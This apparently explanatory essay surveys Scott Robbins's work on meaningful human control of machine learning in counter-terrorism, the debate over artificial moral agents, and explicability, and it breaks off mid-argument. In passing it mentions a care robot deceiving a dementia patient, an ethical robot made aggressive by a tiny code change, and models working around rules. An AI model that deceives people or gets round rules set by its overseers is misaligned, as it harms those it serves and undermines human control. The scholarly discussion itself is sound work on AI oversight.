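# Scott Robbins on explicability, artificial moral agents and meaningful human control

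## Machine learning against terrorism and the problem of control

Scott Robbins is an American philosopher of technology who writes about the control of artificial intelligence (AI), especially when states use it for security. He trained and worked as a computer scientist, then took a master's degree in ethics and technology at the University of Twente. He defended his doctoral thesis, supervised by the philosophers Seumas Miller and Ibo van de Poel, at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) on 22 January 2021. Miller also led a European Research Council project on terrorism, whose support Henschke, Reed and colleagues acknowledge in *Counter-Terrorism, Ethics and Technology*, a volume Robbins co-edited. Robbins later worked at the University of Bonn and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, according to his staff pages, CASSIS's *Dr. Scott Robbins* and ARRTI's *Scott Alan Robbins, PhD*.

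In his thesis, *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, Robbins (2021) asks how people can keep meaningful control over machine learning when a state uses it against terrorists. He told Delta, TU Delft's newspaper, that he chose this field because nobody disputes the goal, so only the means are open to debate. He argues that a state must first decide which tasks a machine may be given at all. Robbins thinks that much writing on AI ethics makes the mistake of taking the use for granted and looking for safeguards afterwards, which is like installing CCTV cameras in children's bedrooms and then drafting privacy rules for them. The first three chapters deal with data, bulk surveillance and transparency. In the last three, he rejects machines that reason morally and machines that explain themselves as ways to keep control, and proposes restricting opaque systems to known tasks.

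The problem starts with the difference between hand-coded AI, which Robbins calls "good old-fashioned AI", and machine learning. His example of the first is a program that escapes from a maze by always following one wall. It counts as AI because it can solve mazes its programmer never saw, yet every step follows a rule that a person wrote. Machine learning software has no such rules and derives its way of turning inputs into outputs from examples. Banks use both. A hand-coded system reports any cash deposit above $10,000, which a clerk could do by hand. The Israeli company ThetaRay sells machine learning that picks out unusual patterns of transactions that nobody had previously linked to money laundering. The clerk can give the reason for the first kind of alert, but for the second there may be no reason to give except that the software raised it. Robbins calls this opacity. It matters little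 when software filters spam, but a good deal when it decides who goes on a no-fly list.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention after launch. The campaign group Article 36 proposed that people, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and so stay morally responsible for them. Diplomats and scholars took up the principle quickly, partly because it was vague. In *Meaningful Human Control*, a paper for Article 36, Roff and Moyes grant that "meaningful" mainly marks a concept that still needs a shared definition. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* lists the elements Roff and Moyes wanted states to consider, including predictable technology, accurate information for the user and time to intervene.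 It also describes resistance from the United States, which fears that the term could invite scrutiny of its armed forces.

Robbins extends the idea of meaningful human control to any machine output that can seriously harm someone, and he sorts the existing proposals into two groups. Technology-centred control requires the machine to reason morally, explain its outputs, or satisfy a pair of conditions known as "track and trace". Human-centred control places a person in the process and gives that person certain powers.

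"Track and trace" is the most developed of these ideas. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, people control an action when it comes from their own decision process and that process responds to reasons. The tracking condition adapts the requirement to respond to reasons. A system must "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, so that its behaviour would have been different if the morally relevant facts had been different.

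The tracking condition requires more than a good track record. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies very well, but researchers found that it was responding to snow in the background, so it would label a husky in the snow a wolf. Robbins applies the condition to counter-terrorism. Suppose that software labels a man a terrorist because he regularly downloads the jihadist magazine *Inspire* and searches for ways to evade surveillance. A human analyst might well agree. If she then learned that the man was writing a doctoral thesis on counter-terrorism, she would change her mind, and a system that meets the tracking condition would have to change its output too.

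The tracing condition adapts the second half of the theory. It requires that an outcome can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them to account for its effects. The condition is modelled on the case of a drunk driver, who could not control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for the earlier decision to drink. It does not require anyone to know how the machine reached a particular output. Robbins accepts this condition and thinks that knowing a system's limits would help to meet it.

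Tracking is the harder of the two conditions to apply. A tester can photograph huskies in the snow, but testing a terrorist classifier in the same way would require a list of the facts that ought to change the verdict. That list would have to include the innocent reasons of the doctoral student, the journalist, the court interpreter and the worried father reading what his son reads, and it has no obvious end. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that people may disagree about which reasons are relevant, and that a system can satisfy the conditions while serving bad ends. They state their standard with some precision, but it is far from clear how anyone would show that a machine had met it for a task like this one.

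### A person in or on the loop

The alternative is to give a person the final say. With a human "in the loop", nothing happens until that person approves the output. With a human "on the loop", the process runs by itself and the person can stop it. Robbins thinks that both arrangements often give only the appearance of control, and he names three biases that interfere with real control.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's solution and not look for evidence against it. People who work with an automated aid act correctly more often than people without one when the aid is right, but less often when it is wrong, even with the same evidence in front of them. Assimilation bias is the tendency to fit what one sees into a story already in place. In an example Robbins takes from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, an operator whose system has recommended a drone strike watches people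 load bales of hay onto a truck and mistakes the bales for rifles. Confirmation bias affects what the operator searches for. An operator who is told that a man has a gun looks for the gun and not for signs that he has none.

A person on the loop may also stop paying attention. Robbins imagines someone who has owned a self-driving car for six months without a fault. He asks how closely she will watch the road, and how she will tell a swerve that avoids a crash from one that causes a crash. By the time she understands the situation, it may be over. Robbins calls it "disingenuous" for a company or agency to put someone in this position and then hold them responsible for the failure, but he does not conclude that people should be removed from the loop.

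The evidence for the biases has limits. The studies that Robbins cites date from 1999 to 2014 and deal mostly with pilots, drivers and weapons operators, whose work differs from that of an intelligence analyst who has hours to study a file. They also show that people benefit from an aid whenever the machine is right, so whether a reviewer does better overall with one depends on how often the machine errs. Better training or a second reviewer might weaken the biases.

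Robbins has another argument that does not depend on psychology. Suppose the software has weighed thousands of data points and flags a traveller without giving a reason. The reviewer has no basis for overruling it, because even if she sees nothing suspicious, the system was bought to detect what she cannot see. Training cannot solve this problem. But she can gather her own evidence by pulling records or interviewing the traveller, which makes her veto meaningful. How much of this she can do depends on how many people the machine flags, and how many of them it flags wrongly.

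### Rare targets

Robbins works through a small case. A thousand people buy tickets to the same destination, and 20 of them are terrorists. A program that flags nobody is right about 980 travellers, so its accuracy is 98%, and it has found no terrorists. For rare targets accuracy is close to useless, and Robbins turns to two other measures:

- precision = correct flags ÷ all flags
- recall = correct flags ÷ all real cases

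The program that flags nobody has a recall of 0 out of 20, or 0%. Robbins gives its precision as 0% too, though strictly it is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. A program that flags ten people, nine of them terrorists and one innocent, has a precision of 90%. Its recall is 9 out of 20, or 45%, so eleven terrorists still board the plane. Its accuracy is 98.8%, barely higher than the first program's 98%.

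Adjusting the program to catch more of the eleven will usually flag more innocent people too. Robbins stresses that both kinds of error harm people and that no technical fact settles how to weigh one against the other. Someone has to choose, and this is one of the few points at which a person plainly can control such a system. Published figures often obscure this choice. The British Home Office announced that its detector for Islamic State videos caught 94% of them with 99.995% accuracy. Robbins reads the second figure as precision, but his own example shows why he should not. When propaganda is a tiny share of all uploads, a detector can have high accuracy and still have poor precision.

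Two per cent is also an extraordinarily high share of terrorists for any flight. Robbins takes 100,000 as a high estimate of the number of terrorists in the world and puts this at 0.000014% of the population. The correct figure, for a population of roughly 7.6 billion, is about 0.0013%, or about a hundred times higher. He apparently printed a fraction as a percentage.

The correction does not make screening everyone workable, as a calculation not found in Robbins shows. Suppose a test had 99% recall and a false alarm rate of only 0.1%, far better than anything he describes. Applied to the whole world, it would flag 99,000 terrorists and about 7.6 million innocent people, a precision of about 1.3%. A reviewer who approves by default would approve some 77 errors for every terrorist. On the imaginary flight, where one passenger in 50 is a terrorist, the same test would have a precision of about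 95%. The difference comes entirely from how rare terrorists are in each group, so a vendor's error rates mean little unless we know whom the system will screen.

Nobody has a test that good, and Robbins gives reasons to doubt that anyone could train one. Machine learning needs many examples, but there are few terrorists to learn from, fewer still of any one kind, and hardly any "lone wolves". *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* (Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci, 2020) reaches the same conclusion from machine learning theory. Attacks differ so much from one another that they leave irregular and isolated traces. With few real cases and many variables per person, software will find correlations that hold by chance.

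The labels on the examples are another problem. Police and court records carry the prejudices of the people who made them, and software trained on these records will reproduce those prejudices. Robbins cites ProPublica's analysis of risk scores for 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, which found that black defendants were 77% more likely to receive a high-risk score for future violent crime. In counter-terrorism, such a bias can also make the software miss terrorists. A system trained on past jihadist cases would look for Muslims of Middle Eastern appearance, but on Robbins's reading of the recent record, most terrorists in the United States now seem to be white right-wing extremists.

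Robbins also points out that terrorists adapt to surveillance, whereas the rules of chess and the appearance of a cancerous mole stay the same. Terrorists who learn that agencies monitor phones buy disposable ones, swap SIM cards or move to encrypted apps. Ordinary people change their habits too, so the normal behaviour from which terrorists must be distinguished also shifts. This point is sound but less specific to machine learning than Robbins suggests, because a rule written by an analyst goes out of date in the same way, though the analyst can at least read the rule and see which part has failed.

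### Filters for bulk data

Agencies collect data in bulk to find examples and suspects, knowingly taking in the data of many people who are not suspects. Copying all data that enters or leaves Syria is bulk collection, whereas copying the messages of one Islamic State leader is targeted collection. Robbins judges bulk collection by just cause, proportionality, right intention and proper authority, which are criteria from just intelligence theory, an adaptation of the ethics of war to spying.

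In Robbins's account, an agency copies traffic from an internet cable and holds it briefly. A filter discards whatever does not match, the rest goes into storage, and an analyst later searches the store. Robbins compares the first step to an airport conveyor belt. Every bag passes through the scanner, but security has collected a bag only when the machine diverts it for inspection. As long as analysts cannot reach the data before the filter has run, the agency has to justify the filter rather than the copying. "Everything encrypted" describes a group far too wide for just cause. "Everything encrypted that comes from Syria" might pass if there is evidence that this group is engaged in terrorism against the collecting state.

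A trained classifier comes with no such description of the group it selects, so nobody can produce evidence that this group poses a threat. Robbins concludes that using it as a filter violates just cause. He considers the good objection that a classifier more accurate than any filter people can put into words would protect privacy better, because fewer innocent people's messages would be stored. Doctors may accept opaque software that recognises skin cancer better than they do, and the same reasoning could apply here. Robbins answers that terrorists, unlike moles, are a moving target, so nobody can show that the classifier works. He concedes that an algorithm that proved "robust and effective" could acceptably replace a filter that people can state, but he thinks this highly improbable.

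The concession changes the argument. Just cause either requires a group that someone can describe, and good performance cannot supply the description, or it requires only good performance, in which case the fault was missing evidence rather than opacity. Robbins does not choose between these, and in the conclusion of the same chapter he lists a rule against AI filters with no exception. The conditional version, which allows filters that perform well, is easier to defend. When a filter has high precision, most of the people it selects are involved in terrorism, and that is the kind of evidence just cause requires. At a precision of 1.3% there is no such evidence. The agency then has to show that its filter works on the population it will actually search.

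The other principles give firmer rules. Right intention means that an agency should delete data once the threat that justified the filter has passed. Robbins's example is a British filter on Irish traffic that continues after the IRA's campaign has ended. Proper authority rules out laws that force companies to keep data they would otherwise delete. On proportionality, he admits that the evidence is thin, though he cites a Pew poll in which a quarter of Americans said they had changed their online behaviour because of government surveillance.

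Robbins and the philosopher Adam Henschke add that citizens who do not know what the state does in their name cannot withdraw their support for it. The two ask governments to audit bulk data for citizens' records collected by accident, and to publish how well the programmes prevent attacks.

### Whether "terrorist" can be measured

All these calculations assume that someone could say which 20 of the 1,000 travellers are terrorists, which Yee (2024) doubts in *Construct Validity in Automated Counter-Terrorism Analysis*. Unlike a person's height, which can be measured whatever the observer values, whether an act is terrorism depends partly on whether the observer thinks it legitimate, and on whether states can commit terrorism. One review of more than 100 definitions found at most one common element, the production of violence. A 2014 Saudi law extended the definition to calls for atheism.

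Yee draws three problems from this. The category may not pick out a single kind of thing, different models of it may conflict, and a model may become outdated as the meaning of the word changes. Software trained on the eighteenth-century sense of "terrorism", which meant violence by the state, would miss most attacks today. His evidence that models conflict is the weakest part of the argument. He compares a classifier with 95% accuracy to a model with false positive rates of up to 21%, but the first predicts the type of weapon and the second predicts the location of attacks, so the difference is little evidence of conflict. His stronger point is that nearly half the attacks recorded between 2002 and 2019 in the Global Terrorism Database, the standard source, have unknown perpetrators. A model trained on those records can therefore learn only about the terrorists who were identified.

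Robbins's measures, precision and recall, compare a machine's output with a label, and the label can be wrong. Yee cites research by Sarah Shoker on American drone strikes before 2012, when officials routinely treated men and boys of military age as combatants by default and left them out of the count of civilian dead. A targeting system scored against such records would look precise even if many of the men and boys it helped to kill were civilians.

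States have gone ahead regardless. Yee reports that, as of 2024, the Israeli military was using a system called Lavender to identify alleged Hamas operatives for air strikes, and that the Pentagon's Project Maven had been developing image recognition for drones since 2017. The best-documented case is an older US National Security Agency program, SKYNET, which searched phone records for likely terrorist couriers. According to leaked slides, its false positive rate was 0.18%. That rate is damaging because real couriers are so rare; Yee mistakenly calls it very high because the base rate is also high. Yee reports that over 55 million phones were tracked in Pakistan, and 0.18% of that is about 99,000 phones.

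However, human judgement is unreliable, so machine learning would not have to be very accurate to improve on it. Yee also reports that 90% of the more than 200 people killed by American drones in Operation Haymaker, in Afghanistan in 2012 and 2013, were not the intended targets. He takes this as a reason not to automate a process that already fails, but someone else could take it as a reason to try. Finding out who was right would require agreed labels, which Yee says are missing.

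Robbins allows one exception. Software may look for particular, known individuals, because finding Osama bin Laden requires a photograph or a voice recording, not a theory of terrorism. People have already made the judgement, and anyone can check whether the machine found the right man. Robbins made a similar distinction when he spoke to Delta. If a camera system reports that a person is "loitering", defined as staying within two metres for more than two minutes, an operator can check the footage to see whether the report is correct, but nothing on the footage would settle whether the same person is "suspicious".

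## Should robots be given moral reasoning?

In Robbins's exception for known individuals, people make the moral judgement before the machine starts work. Machine ethics is the research programme that tries to build artificial moral agents, machines that can make such judgements themselves. Such a machine might satisfy the tracking condition, because it would respond to the relevant moral reasons without a person pointing them out. Robbins and Aimee van Wynsberghe, both then at TU Delft, examined the programme in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018, in print 2019).

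Van Wynsberghe and Robbins define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons morally about a situation without direct, real-time human input. The reasoning must aim "at going beyond safety and security decisions", so a robot that merely stops when someone walks in front of it does not qualify. Earlier critics had argued that robots should remain tools, or that nobody could agree on which ethical theory to program. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins set aside these objections, and the question of whether anyone can build such a machine, to ask only whether there is a good reason to build one. They count six reasons in the literature but discuss seven: inevitability, preventing harm, complexity, public trust, preventing immoral use, better moral reasoning than ours, and a better understanding of morality. They suspect that these reasons convince people mainly because machine ethicists combine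 them, arguing that robots need morals because they are coming and could hurt us.

A few prototypes exist. *Making Moral Machines* (Formosa and Ryan, 2021), the fullest defence of the programme against this critique, mentions Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", which applies the laws of war as constraints on a military robot. It also mentions Susan and Michael Anderson's EthEl, which weighs the harm of a missed dose against the patient's right to decide when a patient refuses medicine. Formosa and Ryan borrow the philosopher James Moor's distinction between "implicit" and "explicit" ethical agents. A cash machine is an implicit agent, since it pays out the right sum without representing honesty. An explicit agent represents moral rules or values and acts on them. The dispute is only about explicit agents.

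### A moral setting and a moral decision

Machine ethicists say that robots will inevitably enter hospitals, care homes and armies, and will therefore need moral reasoning. One of them, Matthias Scheutz, adds that almost any everyday situation can become morally charged if a robot's action or inaction might harm someone. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that harm includes the misuse of personal data, so on Scheutz's view the television, the fridge and the kettle would need moral reasoning too.

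Their main reply is that working in a morally charged setting differs from being responsible for a moral decision there. A therapy dog in a care home could injure a frail resident. Its trainer makes it safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls, estimates from a caller's speech and breathing whether the caller is at risk of a heart attack. Lives are at stake, but the operator decides what to do, so Corti has no moral decision to make. If machine ethicists mean that machines in such settings will inevitably take over the moral decisions, Corti is a counterexample. If they mean only that machines will be present, that is no reason to give them moral reasoning, since a hospital's coffee machine is present too.

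Much of the paper depends on this distinction, and the sharpest criticism of it comes from the philosopher Fabio Fossa. He is one of eight contributors to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), who answer the paper reason by reason and often disagree with one another. Fossa points out that Corti only supports an operator. If a task calls for moral judgement when a person does it, automating the whole task hands that judgement to the machine, whether or not anyone planned it. A system that replaced emergency operators entirely would be deciding who gets an ambulance. So the distinction has to be drawn by task rather than by setting, such as a hospital.

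Even so, someone has to choose to automate the task. Fossa grants this, though he thinks it naive to expect people to make the choice on moral grounds alone. The roboticist Alan Winfield, another contributor, agrees with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, add that governments can prohibit a use or require a person in the loop. The reply to the claim of inevitability therefore holds, but it does not show that handing over a moral decision is always a mistake, and the better critics make this objection.

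### When safety is not enough

Scheutz also claims that morally competent robots are the only way to minimise harm to people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines by adding safety features or limiting where people use them. Lawn mowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and people don't use chainsaws in daycare centres. If safety is the aim, they say, we should call the product a safe robot, because calling it "moral" encourages people to believe that it cares about them.

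Formosa and Ryan think this is a false choice, and give three kinds of case in which a safe machine falls short. It avoids harming people but will not pull someone out of a river. It cannot decide which of two patients should get the only dose of a medicine. It may insist that a patient take her pills when she has every right to refuse. They want machines to use moral reasoning in such cases only where leaving the judgement to a person would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate.

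Their favourite example is a self-driving car that cannot stop in time and will hit somebody whatever it does. The car cannot consult a human in half a second. They describe a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number, and classify it as a simple artificial moral agent because it applies a utilitarian rule. But the engineer who wrote the rule has already decided whom to spare, and the car only has to count. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas, writing in Poulsen and colleagues, thinks such cars should probably comply with the law through rules their designers build in, without moral reasoning of their own. That seems the better description, because people can make the moral decision in advance.

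In Fossa's harder case, a patient of sound mind, weakened by illness, decides to stop eating. Her robot carer keeps feeding her without hurting her, which is safe but wrong. A designer could program the robot to stop when a competent patient refuses food, but someone must then judge whether she is competent, and no simple rule will do that reliably. There is time to call a doctor, though. The Andersons would have their own care robot call the doctor when a patient starts to drink heavily, if the doctor has told it to report this.

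The reply to the harm argument therefore holds against Scheutz's "only way" claim, but a care robot has to get more than safety right. Whether it should use moral reasoning for the rest depends a good deal on what counts as "too inefficient". Almost any organisation with more cases than staff could call its human reviewers too inefficient, including a border agency that screens millions of travellers.

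### Machines that nobody can predict

According to the complexity argument, as robots grow more complex, engineers cannot foresee every situation they will meet or what they will do in it. Engineers therefore cannot program the right response beforehand, and the robot must work it out itself. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that people can restrict the setting instead. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, could not predict its next move, but this was harmless because all it could do was play Go.

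Formosa and Ryan object that a road is not like a Go board, and that confining self-driving cars to closed zones would leave everyone else exposed to human drivers, who are more dangerous. The philosopher Erica Neely argues that the paper applies a double standard, since society locks up people who have broken its rules but does not restrict everyone in advance because a few may turn out badly. That is true, but we have long experience of how strangers usually behave and none with a new kind of machine.

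The complexity argument has a more basic problem. If engineers cannot predict what a complex robot will do, they may not be able to predict the results of its moral reasoning either. Winfield denies that complexity is a special reason to build artificial moral agents, and says such agents would need tougher testing and closer oversight than other robots. Adding moral reasoning might make an unpredictable machine behave better, but someone would have to show that it did.

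Developers of general-purpose language models now face this problem in practice. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI (October 2026) reasons that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, which is close to the complexity argument. The values in its guidance include honesty and care, so this judgement concerns more than safety. By contrast, THE Journal reported in September 2026 that Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models ranks human control above autonomy and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

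Van Wynsberghe and Robbins were writing about robots, and their definition, read literally, excludes a model without a body. Applying it to these models therefore goes beyond their paper. Formosa and Ryan also count software. On their reading, a model that works alone on a long task and has to weigh honesty against its user's wishes would meet the definition, at least in what it does, because nobody supplies the moral reasoning in real time and more than safety is at stake. A model that followed Microsoft's draft would have less room for such judgement, but it would still have to recognise when an action breaks a rule.

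None of this proves the complexity argument right, because the need for judgement arose from companies' choice to sell models that take on almost any request. They could have restricted the setting, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins advise. But the example of AlphaGo makes that advice look easier to follow than it is. A Go program loses nothing by being restricted to Go, whereas a general-purpose assistant restricted to a few known tasks loses most of what people buy it for. The reply still holds in that companies can choose restriction, but the paper does not consider how much they would give up.

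### Trust and misuse

Some machine ethicists expect the public to trust robots more if robots can reason morally. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whom or what the public would be trusting. Trust in the algorithm requires that people can see how it works, trust in the designers requires a code of conduct, and trust in the development process requires standards and certificates, as with Fairtrade goods. They also find it inconsistent to promote moral machines both because robots are unpredictable and because moral machines would be trustworthy.

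The charge of inconsistency is hasty. Rosas argues that the dangerous machine is one that understands the world but has no moral rules, and that supplying the rules might make it both safer and easier to trust. Neely observes that we trust other people who are neither transparent nor perfectly consistent, because of how they usually behave. The rest of the reply is sound, and several critics largely accept it. Winfield doubts that people's trust would track a robot's ethical behaviour, and notes that nobody knows without field trials. Formosa and Ryan conclude that trust counts neither for nor against such machines in general. For instance, a care robot with moral reasoning might deceive a patient with dementia so that she takes her medicine, which would make it less trustworthy.

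Moral reasoning might also let a robot refuse to take part in wrongdoing. In the film *Robot & Frank*, a retired burglar talks his robot into helping him steal. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a robot which overrules people limits their autonomy, and that it is often unclear what counts as misuse. In one of their examples, a woman who has been drinking with her partner tries to drive away from his violence, but the car's breathalyser stops the engine from starting. In another, an elderly person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine.

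The breathalyser example weakens their argument, because the lock that traps the woman has no moral reasoning. As Formosa and Ryan say, a machine that could take her situation into account might do better. The wine is a better example, but Neely thinks the answer depends mostly on what the robot is for. A robot that serves as a second pair of hands should fetch the glass. A care robot that the patient has accepted for the sake of her health may have grounds to refuse, although in palliative care it might be right to bring her the wine.

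Neely nevertheless calls the prevention of misuse "a pretty bad reason" for building moral machines, since people can misuse almost any object. Winfield gives a stronger reason for caution. In experiments, he and Dieter Vanderelst turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by changing less than one line of code. Explicit moral rules give an attacker an obvious target. So although the original reply is weak, the argument from misuse still fails, because moral reasoning creates an opportunity for misuse as well as a defence against it.

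### Better judges than people

The computer scientist James Gips wrote in 1994 that few human beings live as moral saints, "but a robot could". Arkin claims that robots would not rape or pillage in war. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that calling a machine a better moral reasoner presupposes a standard of moral truth, and philosophers disagree about whether there is one and how anyone could know it. They add that emotions may be necessary for moral judgement. And if we handed our moral decisions to machines, we might lose the skill of making them, which Aristotle thought essential to a good life.

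The demand for a standard would also rule out ordinary moral judgements. We don't need to settle whether moral truths are independent of human attitudes to say that a soldier who spares prisoners behaves better than one who shoots them. Rosas makes a similar point about human rights, which few of us would give up because of a sceptical philosophical argument. The Andersons sensibly propose that machines should not act autonomously in any field where there is no consensus about what is right. This would exclude much of counter-terrorism, where people disagree even about who is a terrorist.

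Loss of skill is a real drawback, but it depends on how much people hand over to machines. Neely compares moral machines to calculators, which have not taken over all her arithmetic. The claim that robots would make better moral decisions than people remains unproven because the evidence is weak, a simpler reason than the one van Wynsberghe and Robbins stress. Arkin's robots would lack some human motives for atrocity, but that does not show that they would judge well whom to shoot. Winfield, who has built robots that face simple ethical dilemmas, says his experiments show that it is a fallacy to think robots can resolve them better than people.

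Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give their weakest reply to the last argument, that building moral machines would teach us about morality. They reply that people's actual reasoning depends on emotion, circumstance and evolution and has little to do with ethical theories, so programming a theory would not help us understand human morality. But Gips hoped to learn about the assumptions within ethical theories, which their reply does not address. Formosa and Ryan report that the Andersons used machine learning to derive a principle of medical ethics from expert judgements, and that the Andersons say nobody had stated it before. Sison and Redín say that we might gain such knowledge in other ways, but that is true of most research. The argument succeeds, but only as a reason for laboratory work, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins do not want to stop.

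### Whether a machine can act morally at all

Sison and Redín accept the paper's conclusion but think it needs deeper support, which they draw from Aristotle's account of voluntary action. On that account, a voluntary act originates in an agent who knows what he is doing and wants the end he pursues. A machine's goals come from outside, and it selects only the means. Its work is what Aristotle calls *poiesis*, or making, which we judge by the product, as when we call a chair good regardless of who made it. Moral action is *praxis*, or doing, which we judge partly by the agent's intention, so giving to the poor for publicity is worth less than giving out of generosity. On this view, a machine can be useful or reliable but never moral.

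The argument has two weaknesses. Sison and Redín base it on the soul as the source of life and choice, and they admit that the soul is "empirically unverifiable". They also rely heavily on the claim that a machine can only follow its algorithm. That claim fits hand-coded AI better than machine learning, although people still set the training goal.

A machine ethicist could also accept the whole argument and continue the work. Fossa thinks that artificial moral agents are best understood as tools that choose between options under constraints that matter morally to us. Such a tool might handle a patient's refusal of medicine well without being an agent in Aristotle's sense. There is wide agreement, however, that it could not be held responsible for the result. The Andersons want the blame for a machine's unethical behaviour to fall on the people who designed and built it, and Formosa and Ryan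 would let regulation make manufacturers or owners liable. Meaningful human control requires more than liability and is harder to arrange, since a manufacturer can pay for a crash that it had no means of foreseeing.

### From weak reasons to a moratorium

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call for a moratorium on selling robots that are said to have ethical reasoning skills, to protect the public while academics continue to study them. They also argue that the burden of proof is on machine ethicists, who must find better reasons for the project.

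The moratorium does not follow from the seven replies. Companies sell many things that nobody needs, and we do not usually ban a product because the arguments for making it are poor. In 2020, a critic in the same journal, *Science and Engineering Ethics*, attacked this inference and offered a presumptive case for allowing sales. The critic argues that protecting willing buyers by taking away their choice is paternalistic, and that there are remedies short of a ban if sellers mislead people. Winfield called the demand premature because the only explicit ethical agents in 2019 were a handful of laboratory prototypes.

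A ban would need evidence of harm. The harm that van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe most clearly is deception, when people come to believe that a "moral" robot cares about them. The Andersons, who build such machines, also think it is wrong to fool vulnerable people this way. A rule about what sellers may claim would address the deception directly and leave the machines on the market.

The burden of proof is easier to defend, as long as it applies to particular tasks rather than the whole field. Formosa and Ryan go some way towards meeting it for care robots, which have to respect a patient's wishes many times a day. They would find it much harder to meet for the decisions that concern Robbins in his thesis. An agency deciding whether to put someone on a no-fly list, unlike a car about to crash, usually has time for an official to look at the evidence, make the decision and answer for it.

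## Should AI have to explain its decisions?

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues against requiring AI to be explicable. An official who is accountable for putting someone on a no-fly list has to be able to give reasons, and if software recommended the name, it seems natural to require reasons from the software too. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed in 2018 that AI making "socially significant decisions" should be explicable, so that people can get "a factual, direct, and clear explanation of the decision-making process". Google promised "relevant explanations", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for "intelligible machines".

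Robbins objects only to the claim that it is wrong to use an output without an explanation. He accepts that explanations can add to knowledge. Meteorologists might learn something from a program that forecasts the weather well, and Garry Kasparov might learn from a program's reasons for a chess move. Robbins admits that these principles were probably not meant to cover all AI, but complains that their wording either does so or leaves the limits unclear. This is a little unfair to Floridi, whose wording includes a limit, though a vague one.

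### What the explanation is for

Robbins thinks the principle of explicability is meant to preserve meaningful human control, meaning that a person can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule an output. He thinks finding out what went wrong after an accident is too narrow a purpose. Everyone knows there is something to investigate when a self-driving car hits a barrier, but if a bank's software wrongly refuses a loan, nobody may notice unless someone can see the reasons.

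He infers that the explanation should go to the software's user, not to the person affected. A heat map of the parts of a brain scan that contributed most to a diagnosis helps a physician but means little to the patient. A rejected loan applicant may be interested to hear that her debt-to-income ratio counted against her, but only someone who knows lending can say whether the ratio justified a refusal. Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, also focus on the user. A bank employee who endorses a decision without knowing the reasons for it can only point to the AI's recommendation, and they think she is then acting as an instrument of the software. Unlike Robbins, they conclude that there is a moral duty to provide explanations.

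The explanation must consist of considerations, meaning features of the case that count for or against the decision. In 2015, Google's image software labelled two young black people as gorillas. Google could have said that the photograph correlated with training images labelled "gorilla", but this causal account would have satisfied nobody. A good track record can't replace an explanation either. If the best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge in a patient, her reputation does not explain why she left it there. Even a correct output can have a bad explanation. Software might label a man dangerous because of his race, and he might be dangerous, but a judge would still need to know that reason to reject it.

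### Decisions and deciders

Robbins first argues that the need for an explanation comes from the act, and in particular from the harm it can do. When his daughter hits her brother, he demands an explanation, but when she suddenly starts dancing and cannot say why, he doesn't mind, even though the same child does both. He therefore calls the principle that AI must be explicable misdirected, because it bases the need for an explanation on who or what makes the decision. Adding "if the decision significantly affects someone" would not fix the principle, he says, because people would then be sorting decisions, and the rule would no longer be about AI.

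Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, are sympathetic to this argument. But a 2023 defence of the explicability principle in medical ethics offers a reason to single out AI. Critics say that doctors often cannot explain their own decisions, so demanding explanations only from AI is a double standard. According to the defence, other people can often find a doctor's reasons in her training and the norms of her profession, even when she cannot state them, whereas software has no such background to consult. This may justify extra care with AI, but it does not show that harmless decisions need an explanation from anybody.

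The second argument is that requiring all AI to explain its decisions would deprive people of useful software for no good reason. Some opaque software does no harm, or leaves a person to check the result. The requirement would forbid such software or force developers to use weaker hand-coded programs. When software flags a card payment as fraud, for example, the bank locks the card until the customer confirms the payment. A false alarm is annoying, but the customer knows whether she made the purchase. Robbins also defends software that classifies moles from photographs and outperforms dermatologists. If it labels a mole malignant, the patient has a biopsy. Doctors also find it hard to say what a malignant mole looks like.

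The mole software is less harmless than Robbins suggests. A biopsy corrects a false alarm, but if the software labels a cancer benign, there may be no biopsy and the cancer may not be found in time. Robbins notes that the software performs poorly on dark skin, so such errors would be more likely for patients with dark skin. He is right that an explanation would not fix this, because the fault is poor performance and not a bad reason. But a missed cancer can kill, and by his own first argument, decisions that can cause harm need an explanation. A better defence of the software is that a biopsy shows whether a mole was malignant, so researchers can measure how often the software is wrong. They cannot do this for software that labels travellers "suspicious", because no comparable test can confirm the label.

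### The catch

The third argument concerns decisions that do need an explanation, such as refusing a loan. Robbins compares it to the rule in Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22* that airmen can stop flying if they are insane, but that asking to stop proves them sane. The argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation gives a person control only if she can tell whether the considerations in it are acceptable.
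2. She can tell this only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable for the decision.
3. If people know which considerations are acceptable, they can write them into a hand-coded program, whose reasons are open to inspection.
4. Therefore, wherever explanations would give people control, they do not need machine learning.

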